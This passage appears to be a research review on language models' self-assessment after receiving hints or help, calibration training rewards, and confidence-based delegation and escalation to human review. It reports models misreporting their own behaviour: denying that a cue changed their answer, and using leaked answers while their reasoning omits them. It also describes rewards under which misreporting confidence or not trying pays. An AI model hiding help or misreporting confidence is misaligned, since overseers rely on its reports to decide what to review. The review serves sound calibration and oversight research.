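Two Qwen models failed in opposite ways. The table shows how often each said that removing the cue would change its answer, along with the judgement of Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations as an outsider:

| Answers by | Judge | Reddit, cue decisive | Reddit, cue irrelevant | MMLU, cue decisive | MMLU, cue irrelevant |
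|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Itself | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | Claude Opus 4.8 | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Itself | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Claude Opus 4.8 | 32% | 3% | 62% | 3% |

Qwen3-8B nearly always reported that the cue had changed its answer, even when it would have given the same answer without it. Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model, made the opposite error, which would lead it to overrate its ability. In 81% of the MMLU cases where the cue had changed its answer, it reported that it would have given the same answer anyway. On the Reddit posts, it never reported that the user's opinion had made the difference.

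Claude Opus 4.8 recognised far more of these cases, so the conversations contained evidence that Qwen3.5-397B did not use. Claude had an advantage on MMLU, because Qwen3.5-397B usually answers these questions correctly, and a judge who knew the right answer could easily guess why it had given a wrong answer that matched the cue.

Karvonen and colleagues asked models which answer they would have chosen without the hint, not whether it would have been right. The hints pointed to random options, and many of the answers they produced were wrong. A model could believe that it would have chosen B without the hint and still give B only a 30% chance of being right. But if a model also believes it would have chosen the hinted answer when the hint is correct, it will count successes it owes to the hint as its own and overestimate what it can do alone. The researchers also turned off the models' extended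 reasoning, which might have helped the models work out what they would have answered without the hint.

Models can make the same mistake before they answer. One example in the benchmark by Zeng, Assis and Wang is a simple sum about two people's weights whose answer is 623. When the researchers added a note that one person's "recorded weight" was a pound lower than the problem implied, GPT-5.5 changed its answer to 622 in nine of ten runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. Asked separately whether the note would change their answers, both models answered no, predicting that they would rely on their own calculation.

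### Hints that leave no trace in the reasoning

A model might more easily recognise that a hint helped it if it had written down that it used the hint. In *Unspoken Hints*, Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025) found that models often don't mention the hints they use. They asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash to reason step by step through 100 problems from each of four datasets. Some prompts also included the correct answer, presented either as an eminent professor's opinion or as a "restricted data" line apparently left in by mistake.

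On AIME problems, the leaked answer raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 17.5% (17 problems) to 70.8% (68 problems), but the model mentioned the leak in only 3.1% of its responses (three). The leak therefore accounted for roughly 50 correct answers, and nearly all of them came with reasoning that read as if the model had solved the problem alone.

How often Gemini mentioned the hint depended heavily on the hint's form. When the professor gave the answer outright, Gemini never mentioned the hint on the AIME problems. When the professor gave a short arithmetic expression that evaluated to the answer, Gemini mentioned it 78% of the time. It presumably had to work the expression out, and that work appeared in its reasoning. GPT-4o mentioned the same expressions only 14% of the time, and they raised its accuracy much less than the plain answer did.

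The wording of the leaked answer implied that the model was not supposed to see it, which may have discouraged models from mentioning it. But GPT-4o mentioned the professor's answer only 4.2% of the time, even though nothing about it was secret. Gemini's accuracy figures are harder to interpret because they include only responses in the required format. The number of those responses fell from 73 of 100 without a hint to 53 with the leaked answer.

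Models newer than GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash also give misleading explanations of answers they reached with hints. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), explanations from Qwen3.5-9B and a Gemma model made an outside predictor worse at forecasting what the models would do. The remedy was to delete any hint that the model's explanation had left out and have the model answer again. After that, any hint that still influenced an answer also appeared in its explanation. Deleting hints would also help with self-assessment, because the model's answer without the hint is evidence of what it can do alone.

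Leaving a hint out of the reasoning doesn't prove that a model overrates itself. Marioriyad and colleagues never asked the models how confident they were, and a model could use a hint without mentioning it and still recognize that it needed one. The greater danger is that a model will later review its past work with no record of the help. If software deletes the hint from the conversation but keeps the solution, the model sees only a fluent and correct derivation. The same problem arises if an agent's notes list the tasks it completed but not who helped. Even a perfectly rational reader of such a record would conclude that the model was better at the task than it is.

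### Overestimating other people

Tutoring software must similarly judge whether a student can manage the next step. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on recordings of ten students who thought aloud while solving chemistry problems with an automated tutor. For each of 630 steps, the model estimated the probability that the student would get it right.

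The students got about 36% of the steps right. When GPT-4.1 saw only the student's previous remark, it gave each step a 69% chance of being right, on average. When it also saw the problem, the student's earlier inputs and the tutor's feedback, that average rose to 83%. The steps were the same, so the whole 14-point rise was an excess update. The extra information made the model only slightly better at telling which steps would succeed, raising the AUROC from 0.53 to 0.57.

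The dataset records when students asked the tutor for hints, but Borchers and colleagues don't list those records among the information they gave the model. The study therefore can't show whether GPT-4.1 adjusts too little for the hints a student has had. Some requests for hints did appear in the students' remarks. In another part of the study, GPT-4.1 had to continue a student's thinking after the remark "Let's get the second hint". The student was probably stuck, but the model wrote out a complete method for the problem, as an expert would.

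WizardLM-2, a small open model, was less consistent. With more context, its probability estimates also rose, from 82% to 91%, but when it had to answer yes or no, the share of steps it expected the student to get right fell from 88% to 74%.

All of this concerns other people's ability, and a model need not make the same mistake about its own. But it suggests one way that could happen. A model given more of a problem may identify the solution more easily, and may then treat the problem as easy for anyone, whether a student or itself without help.

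### Knowledge of oneself or of the question

How likely a model is to mistake help for its own ability depends on whether its self-assessment reflects that ability or only how hard the question looks. Only a model that tracks its own ability could separate its own contribution from the hint's.

Kadavath and colleagues compared two models trained on different data and found some evidence that P(IK) reflects what the particular model knows. On questions that only one model could answer, P(IK) tended to be higher for that model. A shared sense of difficulty can't explain this difference, because both models were given the same questions.

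Moran and Whiting, who asked models in words, found almost nothing specific to the model. One of their tests compared two ways of predicting whether a model would answer correctly without help. One was the model's own judgement, averaged over 20 repetitions. The other was the average judgement of all the models in the study. The results are AUROCs:

| Questions | Model | Its own judgement | Judgement of all models |
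|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench (contracts) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 |
| MATH | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 |
| SciCode | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 |
| Omni-MATH | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 |
| SQuAD | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 |
| SQuAD | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 |

The group predicted a model's success better than the model itself did in six of the seven cases and about equally well in the other. This doesn't rule out that models have private knowledge of their own ability, because pooling many models' predictions also averages out their individual errors. But any such knowledge was too weak to offset that advantage.

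The models' shared sense of difficulty was not very accurate either. On SQuAD, it correlated with performance at 0.59 across all questions, but at only 0.23 once the researchers removed questions on which nearly all the models had the same result, right or wrong, or the same level of confidence, high or low. Moran and Whiting think the models judge the difficulty of the remaining questions by surface features such as length and vocabulary.

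The two findings can both be true. Kadavath and colleagues trained a separate output on records of each model's successes and failures, which may extract information that the model does not use when asked a yes-or-no question. Studies that train models on their own behaviour have tested this further, with mixed results. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour or each other's. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, as would be expected if it had private information about itself. The researchers note that an earlier study of hints, with the same two models, did find such an advantage, and they can't explain the difference.

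Zeng, Assis and Wang ran a similar comparison and found that models had no consistent advantage in predicting themselves. After training, Qwen3-8B predicted Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour better than Llama did. In a comparison of Qwen3-8B with GPT-OSS-20B, however, models predicted themselves better. General skill at prediction seems to matter at least as much as being the model whose behaviour is predicted.

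*Introspective Coupling* (2026) offers the best evidence on the other side. Qwen3-8B was trained to explain its use of hints while its behaviour was changing. Its explanations came to match its current behaviour better than the original model's behaviour, as long as at least about 70% of the training examples agreed with its current behaviour. At 60% agreement or below, the explanations matched neither. A model can therefore learn to describe its current behaviour, at least in the narrow setting of hinted multiple-choice questions.

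To test whether a model mistakes help for its own ability, a researcher should ask it to estimate another model's chance of success as well as its own. If a model sees a worked solution and then raises its estimates of its own and the other model's unaided success by 15 points each, it has misjudged the difficulty of the problem. If it raises only the estimate for itself, it has mistaken the help for its own ability. A reminder that the problem was hard for other models might correct the first error but not the second.

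### An experiment that would settle the question

The evidence that models mistake help for their own ability is still indirect. Some models fail to notice that a hint decided their answer, and some use answers they were given without saying so, but neither finding measures how far a model overrates its unaided success rate. A direct test would compare a model's estimates of its unaided success rate before and after help with the actual rate at each point.

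The researcher would first divide a large set of problems into three batches of equal difficulty, measured by the model's success rate in fresh sessions. The model estimates its chance of solving each problem in the first batch without hints, then works through a separate set of practice problems with hints. While hints are still available, it estimates its chance of solving each problem in the second batch without them. Finally, the researcher tells the model that there will be no more hints and asks for the same estimates on the third batch. In control sessions, the model does the same practice problems without hints.

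The control group is necessary because practice alone can change both confidence and success. A model may pick up a method from the problems it has just solved, or grow more confident after reading pages of its own fluent work. The researcher therefore has to measure unaided success again at each stage, with the earlier conversation still in place. Invented results might look like this:

| Stage | Hints: stated | Hints: actual | Control: stated | Control: actual |
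|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 50% | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| After practice, hints still available | 70% | 36% | 54% | 32% |
| After the hints are withdrawn | 62% | 36% | 54% | 32% |

All four columns refer to work without hints. While hints are available, stated confidence in the hint group rises by 20 points and actual success by 6, an excess of 14. The excess in the control group is 2 points, so the hints account for the other 12. After the hints are withdrawn, the excess in the hint group falls to 6 points, and the hints account for 4 of them. This model's confidence therefore mostly corrects itself once the hints are gone. The control group shows that 2 points of the 6-point rise in actual success come from practice alone, and the other 4 come from what the hints taught. The test doesn't penalise the model for raising its confidence to match either gain.

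The test is not difficult to run, but it needs many attempts. With 20 attempts at each of 200 problems in a batch, the standard error of the average success rate on that batch is at most 0.8 percentage points. That is small enough to detect a 4-point effect if the stated estimates are also stable and the batches are well matched.

Three variations would show where the error comes from. In the first, the researcher deletes the hints from the conversation but keeps the model's solutions. If the model then overrates itself more than it does when it can see the hints, the missing record of help is causing the difference. The second replaces the hints with irrelevant text of the same length, because some models in Zhang and colleagues' city-guessing game grew more confident after exchanges that gave them no information. In the third, the researcher tells the model that another model wrote the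 solutions, which would separate mistaking help for ability from leniency towards its own work.

The researcher could also count how often the model requests hints on the third batch when each request is penalized. A model that estimates it no longer needs hints should request fewer. The count alone would be a poor measure, because models often call tools for questions they can already answer, but a drop in the hint group and not in the control group would support the stated estimates.

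A rougher version may need no new experiments, because Moran and Whiting have judgements from before and after the help on the same questions, and also measured success without it. For each model, one could take the questions it answered correctly with help and compare how often it said beforehand that it could answer them alone, how often it said so afterwards, and how often it did. If it said so more often afterwards than it had beforehand, and more often than it succeeded alone, that would be direct evidence that seeing the help made the model overrate itself.

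## Training models to report confidence that fits the help

Developers can train a model to judge how much a hint or a search has improved its chances of success. In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at each task, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. If the model states its confidence with each answer, the reward can depend on both the answer and the stated confidence.

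The Brier score, a proper scoring rule, suits this training because it rewards a model most for stating its true chance of success given everything in the prompt, including any help. A model can only learn this for kinds of help similar to those in its training.

### Rewarding accuracy and confidence together

The simplest such reward subtracts a Brier penalty from an ordinary reward for accuracy:

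R = y − w(q − y)².

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, q is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and w is the weight of the penalty. Xuan and colleagues, who compared search with code in their pilot study, also used this reward to train search agents. With w = 1, as in an earlier method called RLCR, a model that states zero confidence gains nothing by answering correctly, because a right answer earns 1 − 1 = 0 and a wrong answer also earns 0.

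A model that accurately reports its chance of success, p, still gains little reward from trying harder on difficult questions. Its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so raising p from 0 to 10% adds only 0.01, compared with 0.1 under a reward for accuracy alone.

Xuan and colleagues therefore designed a margin-separated reward, which keeps every right answer above every wrong one:

- **Right answer:** 1 + u(1 − (1 − q)²)
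- **Wrong answer:** −vq²

The weights u and v set how much confidence matters for right and wrong answers. With both equal to 1, the two rewards compare as follows:

| Answer | Confidence | Brier reward (w = 1) | Margin-separated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.99 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0.9 | −0.81 | −0.81 |

The choice of weights determines whether honesty pays. The expected margin-separated reward is

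p[1 + u(1 − (1 − q)²)] − (1 − p)vq².

Its slope with respect to q is 2pu(1 − q) − 2(1 − p)vq, which is zero when

q/(1 − q) = (u/v) · p/(1 − p).

The odds in the best report are therefore the true odds multiplied by u/v, so the report equals the true probability only when u = v. If wrong answers counted twice as much as right ones (u = 1, v = 2), a model with a 50% chance of success would do best to report 33%.

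With equal weights (u = v = 1), the new reward equals 2y − (q − y)², which is the Brier reward with accuracy counted twice. Setting w to 1/3 in the original formula has a similar effect, because accuracy then counts three times as much as the penalty. The main choice is how much accuracy should count relative to confidence.

### Results with search and code

Xuan and colleagues trained three small Qwen models to search a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The results for Qwen2.5-3B on Natural Questions were:

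| Reward | Success rate | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Brier, w = 1 | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.941 |
| Brier, w = 1/3 | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.677 |
| Margin-separated | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.699 |

The Brier reward with w = 1 gave the best confidence scores but halved the success rate. Success fell in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The model probably stopped trying to answer hard questions and reported zero confidence, which made its failures easy to predict.

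The margin-separated reward lowered calibration error by 23% to 68% across the nine combinations. The largest reduction, from 0.610 to 0.192, was for Qwen2.5-3B on SimpleQA-verified, which was not used in training. The model's success rate there rose by only two points, so the hard-easy effect can't explain the improvement.

An error of 0.303 on Natural Questions is still large. The model's Brier score there was also 0.303, and the two measures are equal when every confidence is either 0 or 100%. So the model probably reported mostly confidences at or near those two values, which would give a user few useful cutoffs to choose from.

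The improvement also carried over to live web search. The trained agents were better calibrated than agents rewarded only for accuracy, and their success rates were within one point of those agents'. Live search is a useful test because it helped more than the local documents did. Qwen2.5-3B answered 36.6% of the SimpleQA-verified questions correctly with the local documents and 76.2% with live search. If it had only learned to state 37% every time, its confidence would have been about 40 points too low with live search. The agent trained only on accuracy was off by 21 points, so the better-calibrated agent must have learned more than to lower its average confidence.

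The same reward helped less with code. On MATH-500, calibration error fell from 0.151 to 0.057, but on the two AIME sets it fell only from 0.692 to 0.573 and from 0.687 to 0.519.

### Training on unreliable passages

Xuan and colleagues let the model learn from rewards when to trust a search. Liu and colleagues instead taught their models explicit rules, using a method called NOVA. The model should rely on its own knowledge when passages contradict each other or none of them helps, and it should ignore irrelevant passages.

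Liu and colleagues made training examples by combining HotpotQA questions with supporting, contradictory and irrelevant passages. The model judged each passage and the set as a whole, then gave an answer and a confidence. They kept only responses that judged the passages correctly and applied the rules. Of these, they chose the response whose confidence was closest to 100% for a right answer or 0% for a wrong one. About 2,000 examples remained, and each model was trained on its own examples.

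Averaging their results over four models and four datasets gives:

| Method | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.405 | 0.662 |
| Rules in the prompt, no training | 0.350 | 0.638 |
| Training on answers and confidence only | 0.406 | 0.646 |
| NOVA | 0.296 | 0.730 |

Training on the same answers and confidence figures without the judgements about the passages didn't improve average calibration. Putting the rules in the prompt lowered calibration error but didn't make confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Only the full method improved both measures, which suggests that the models need to practise judging the help. With five passages instead of the three used in training, NOVA still reduced calibration error by 8 points.

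The filter that picks the best-looking confidence could make the models overconfident. If a model gets a question right half the time, the filter may keep a right answer given with 95% confidence and discard the wrong ones.

A model can also respond to poor documents by declining to answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, reward answers with

2y − 1 − 0.5(c − y)²,

where c is the average probability of the answer's tokens, not a number that the model states. Right answers earn between 0.5 and 1, and wrong ones between −1.5 and −1.

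The reward for declining lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and depends on the model's other attempts at the same question. It is higher when those attempts make it more likely that the model would answer correctly less than half the time. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and declines twice. If one of its six answers is right, the reward for each refusal is about 0.44. If five are right, it is about −0.44. The model therefore learns to decline when it is likely to be wrong given the documents, without anyone labelling in advance which questions it can answer.

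CalibraRL reduced mean calibration error by 30.8% across two models and three datasets. This counts only the questions the models answered, so some of the gain may come from declining questions they would have answered wrongly with high confidence. The method also treats token probabilities as fixed when it updates the model, so it changes which answers the model gives, and confidence changes only as a by-product.

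### Training an agent on final outcomes

An agent's confidence midway through a task can't be checked until the task ends, so Hathidara scored the confidence stated at every step against the run's final result. Qwen2.5-7B made six attempts at each ALFWorld task during training, and each step earned 1 − (c − Y)² for its confidence c, where Y is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. The target is the chance of eventual success given everything so far, so it would automatically account for a hint that arrived partway through, although these runs contained no hints.

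Calibration error over all steps fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115 in four versions of the method. Much of this improvement came from learning that success is rare. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, partly because failed runs last longer, and average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%.

The agent also became better at distinguishing successful runs from failed ones early in a run. At the first step, before the game had responded to any action, the AUROC rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful runs rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. On ALFWorld, the agent had mainly learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail. It got no better at telling its good attempts at a task from its bad ones. In another text game, TextWorld, it improved at this in the first few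 steps.

Small additions to the reward can make it better for an agent to misreport its confidence. Two of the four versions included a bonus of 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), where c is the reported confidence, to keep reports away from 0% and 100%. With that bonus, an agent with no chance of success earns the most reward by reporting about 14%. Those two versions had calibration errors of 0.115 and 0.114, while the two with a different bonus had errors of 0.054 and 0.053.

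Hathidara's reward for success and confidence together shares a flaw with the simple Brier reward, because a model that reports zero confidence earns the same whether it succeeds or fails. The model might therefore stop trying. But the agent's success rate stayed close to its original 20%, so other features of the training seem to determine whether a model stops trying.

### What trained confidence follows

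Good results on a test set don't show what a model has learned to detect. Yax and colleagues trained ten small models to predict their own accuracy. The models' stated confidence before training was almost unrelated to their accuracy (correlation 0.04), while the trained output correlated with accuracy at 0.73 on new topics.

But the predictions followed accuracy only near the training data, and answer consistency elsewhere. For Qwen3.5-9B, the correlations on new topics within each subject were:

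| Subject | With accuracy | With consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The arithmetic topics were very similar, while the medical ones were distinct specialities. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their predictions also switched to following how consistent their answers were. On medical questions where Qwen3.5-9B almost always gave the same wrong answer, its predictions of its own accuracy were far too high and never fell below the 25% expected from guessing.

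Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can detect how settled its answer is on any subject, but a firmly held false belief may seem just as settled as a true one. To know that it is usually wrong about a topic, the model needs to have seen its own results on that topic. In their experiments, models learned to track the consistency of their answers early in training and the accuracy later.

If a model's confidence followed its consistency, a misleading hint could make it more confident and less likely to be right. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, attributing an answer to a dog typically raised the rate at which Qwen chose it from 50% to 92%. Yax and colleagues measure consistency on a scale from 0, when all the options are equally likely, to 1, when the model always picks the same one. If the other three options share the remaining probability equally, the dog's hint raises consistency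 from 0.10 to 0.74 and, when the hinted answer is wrong, lowers the model's chance of being right from 17% to 3%.

This is an inference, since Yax and colleagues didn't test hints. The early experiments by Kadavath and colleagues give some reason for optimism, because a model trained without hints had a lower P(IK) when given bad hints than when given good ones. Still, the training data should probably include misleading hints, just as NOVA's includes misleading passages.

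### Adding information and improving self-knowledge

Retrieval can make a model more reliable and lead it to decline uncertain questions more often. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* that these gains come from the added information and that the model gets no better at assessing what it knows.

To train self-knowledge directly, researchers asked a model trivia questions and, in separate conversations, asked whether it knew the answers. The model earned one point for a correct answer and another if its yes or no matched whether the answer was correct. The researchers made many copies of the model with small random changes to its parameters, scored each copy, and moved the original towards the changes that scored well. This let them reward agreement between two separate conversations, which is difficult with standard training methods.

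Their main measure, d′, compares how often the model says "yes" for questions it gets right (H) and wrong (F):

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A model that says "yes" equally often in both cases scores zero, and one that says it for 70% of right answers and 34% of wrong ones scores about 0.94. Training raised Qwen2.5-3B from 0.29 to 1.02. GPT-5.2, which knew far more of the answers, scored 0.94.

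A model might say it knows an answer merely because the topic is familiar. To test for this, the researchers first taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model facts about invented events, then trained it to judge whether it knew the answers to ordinary trivia questions. Its d′ on the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65, although it had never been trained to judge whether it knew them.

However, this reward doesn't train the model to report probabilities. If p is the model's chance of success, a "yes" earns 2p points on average and a "no" earns 1, so the model does best to say "yes" whenever p is above 50%. A hint that raised p from 60% to 90% shouldn't change the answer.

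For a user who will always have search, it makes little difference whether a model's reliability comes from retrieved information or from self-knowledge. The difference matters when search is removed, because the model loses the added success that depended on it. Park and colleagues trained and tested their models without such help, so their results don't show whether better self-knowledge would help a model recognise which of its successes depended on it.

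### Rescaling confidence afterwards

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and correct its confidence with a formula. Temperature scaling, a common method, divides the log-odds of each confidence estimate by a fixed number T. With T = 2, a confidence of 90% becomes 75%. Choosing T requires only a set of tasks with known results, so the method works even for models the developer can't train.

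Rescaling of this kind keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so it can't improve AUROC. In Xuan and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, temperature scaling lowered Qwen2.5-3B's calibration error only from 0.528 to 0.500 and left its AUROC at 0.600. The test was weak because they fixed T at 1.5 instead of fitting it to the data. But no value of T would have been enough, because temperature scaling can't move a confidence from above 50% to below it, and this model was right only 43.1% of the time. A fitted curve doesn't have this limit, and one corrected the average confidence of coding agents far better than a bug-finding prompt did.

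Training can have the same weakness as rescaling. When Park and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with an existing calibration method, calibration error fell from 73.3% to 2.1%, but AUROC rose only from 0.60 to 0.64, compared with 0.75 for their own method.

A correction can also become outdated when the help changes. On SimpleQA-verified, Qwen2.5-3B without calibration training behaved much like a model that always states 96% confidence. A correction curve fitted to its results with the local documents would lower 96% to about 35%. With live search, that 35% would be 41 points too low, while the original 96% would be 20 points too high.

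Developers could fit one calibration curve for each kind of help and another for work without help. On average, confidence would then rise by the right amount when the model received help. But a single curve for hinted questions would correct the model's confidence in the same way after a good hint as after a bad one, unless its original confidence already differed between the two.

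## Using self-assessment to delegate subtasks and escalate to humans

Software can divide a large job among several models. One model, the planner, splits the job into subtasks, such as finding a bug, writing a fix and updating the documentation, and sends each to another model, often with a plan, some worked steps or the output of an earlier subtask. That model does the work and reports its confidence. If the confidence is high enough, the software accepts the work. Otherwise, it sends the work to a person or another model for review.

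Hints, worked steps and tools can distort a model's confidence both before a subtask, when the software uses it to assign the work, and afterward, when the software uses it to decide whether to accept the result.

### When to accept work without review

Suppose an undetected error costs L, a review costs c, and a review finds and fixes every error. If a piece of work is right with probability p, accepting it costs (1 − p)L on average and reviewing it costs c. Accepting is cheaper when (1 − p)L < c, or

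p > 1 − c/L.

If an error costs 10 and a review costs 2, the threshold is 80%.

Now suppose a model reports 85% confidence after seeing a plan, but such work is right only 60% of the time. The software accepts the work because the expected cost of errors, calculated from the reported confidence, is 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 per task. The actual expected cost is 0.4 × 10 = 4, twice the cost of reviewing every task.

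A higher cutoff can correct overconfidence that is always the same size. If a model's reports are always 10 points too high, the software can accept its work above 90% instead of 80%. But if the same model's reports are 25 points too high when it has help, an aided report of 92% means a 67% chance of success, and accepting the work has an expected loss of 3.3. Aided work would need a separate cutoff of 105%, which no report can reach, so the software should review all of it.

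The chance of an error also grows with the number of subtasks. Suppose a job has five subtasks, all of which must be right, and errors are independent. If each subtask has an 85% chance of being right, the whole job would succeed 44% of the time, but at 60% it would succeed only 8% of the time. An early error can also spoil later subtasks, because the next model receives the faulty work as help. Early subtasks should therefore have a higher threshold. If an error there costs 40 instead of 10, the threshold rises to 95%.

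Real reviewers miss some errors. If a reviewer catches a share d of them, a reviewed task costs c + (1 − p)(1 − d)L, and the threshold becomes 1 − c/(dL). The threshold is 60% for a reviewer who catches half the errors. The work is no safer in this case, but the threshold falls because a weaker review prevents less of the expected loss.

### Records earned with help

A pipeline can fail even when every confidence report is accurate. Suppose model A fixes 85% of bugs when the planner gives it worked steps, and correctly reports 85% confidence. The software records the 85% success rate without noting that A had worked steps. Later, to save money, it sends A some bugs without them, and A fixes only 50%. If each error costs 10 and the software accepts this work because of A's record, errors cost an average of 5 per task instead of the expected 1.5.

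Model B, which fixes 70% of bugs without help, would have been a better choice. Its record is lower, so its work would have gone to review, at a cost of 2 per task. The software chooses A because 35 points of A's record came from help that the record doesn't show.

Human help is common in real records of agents' work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. In the six months before the report, a person stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Counting all of these successes as the agents' own would more than double the number they achieved alone. Some of the assisted tasks might have succeeded anyway, so the count can't show how much of the success depended on help.

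### Success rates for different kinds of work

A single record for each model also hides large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's follow-up report in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how often agents succeed without human intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimate from August to mid-October was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

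With the example costs, even the monitoring work falls just short of the 80% threshold, and accepting the code unreviewed would cost 7.5 per task. If an agent did equal amounts of both and always reported 52% confidence, its reports would match its average success rate but be 27 points too low for monitoring and 27 points too high for the code.

Success also depends on the length of the task. Between March and October, agents' completion rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight. Researchers also changed what they gave to agents over that period, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the rise. A record that improved because people learned which tasks to hand over would overstate how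 well the model would do on tasks that software assigned without that judgement.

These figures come from estimates of success, not from the agents' own confidence, so they don't show whether the agents can identify which kinds of work they are bad at. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should measure these uneven profiles directly. A pipeline could use such a profile to set a different starting estimate for each kind of subtask.

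### Contracts that models can decline

A mistaken self-assessment does more damage if the model acts on it, for example by taking on work it should decline. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering models nine paid contracts in sequence, each for one Python task. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. It earned $1 if its code passed the tests, lost $1 if it failed, and got nothing if it declined. Earlier contracts and their outcomes stayed in the conversation, and the prompt included an instruction to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

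The researchers built the offers from tasks that either all the models had solved or all had failed, with small adjustments for two newer models. Each offer had a 50% chance of being solvable, so accepting everything and declining everything both earned nothing on average. A model that could always tell which tasks it would solve would earn an average of 50 cents per offer, or $4.50 over the nine offers.

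No model fully corrected its overconfidence. Even after repeated failures, the models' average estimates of success stayed above 50%. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates and earned roughly nothing throughout. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates only somewhat, but by the fifth offer it accepted about half the contracts, and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience. Most of the gain came from accepting fewer contracts, and the models became only slightly better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones.

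The models' choices were nearly always consistent with accepting contracts above a confidence cutoff. A contract with success probability p is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars on average, so a cutoff of 50% would maximize average profit. The models' cutoffs were higher, which economists call risk aversion. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the choices were approximately rational given the models' estimates, and that the models lost money because those estimates were too high.

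That is a fairly weak test of rationality, because the researchers inferred each model's attitude to risk from the same choices they were judging. The models also wrote their estimate immediately before their decision, so they may have made the decision agree with the estimate. Still, a modest fall in confidence caused a large fall in accepted contracts, so a hint that raised confidence modestly could cause a model to accept many more.

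### Passing questions to a teammate

An experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, avoids the problem of written estimates by having a model play a "Delegate Game" instead. The model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate, and tries to maximise the team's score. It first sees examples of the teammate's right and wrong answers, so it can judge how good the teammate is. It should answer when it is more likely than the teammate to be right.

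The researchers had already tested each model alone on all the questions. When the models had the option to delegate, eight of the eleven scored better than chance would explain on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only two did on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

Question format accounted for much of the difference. Several models that had failed on the factual questions succeeded once the researchers added answer options. When the researchers removed the options from the science questions, most models did much worse. The options seem to have helped models decide which questions to pass on, so a model that delegates well when given options may delegate badly without them.

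To measure the decisions more directly, the researchers correlated each choice to answer or delegate with whether the model had been right when tested alone. A perfect score is 1, and the best score was 0.32. If a model knew half the answers and kept half the questions, a score of 0.32 would mean it made the right choice 66% of the time. Part of this score could come from surface clues such as the length of the question.

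Models also differed in how readily they delegated. Grok-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too many questions, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered too many themselves. The pattern was similar when there was no teammate and models could only skip a question, so misjudging the teammate doesn't explain it. If a pipeline lets each model decide when to escalate, the threshold will therefore vary by model, and it may not reflect how harmful an error is compared with how much work a review takes.

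### Changing confidence to change the decision

Both experiments leave open whether confidence causes these decisions or only accompanies them. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tried to settle this by changing confidence inside a model. They first gave models 1,000 SimpleQA questions in multiple-choice form and measured confidence from the token probabilities, which they rescaled to match accuracy. They then asked the same questions with an extra option to abstain.

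GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence from the earlier session predicted these decisions far better than question difficulty did. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. Under the acceptance rule, that threshold is right if the penalty for a wrong answer is about 4.3 times the penalty for abstaining.

But GPT-4o applied this threshold loosely. According to the fitted curve, it still abstained about a quarter of the time when its confidence was 100%, and answered about a fifth of the time when its confidence was 50%. Its accuracy was 63.7% on all questions and only 69.1% on those it answered. The token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones well (AUROC 0.90), so software that kept only the most confident 43.4% of answers could probably have reached an accuracy above 90%.

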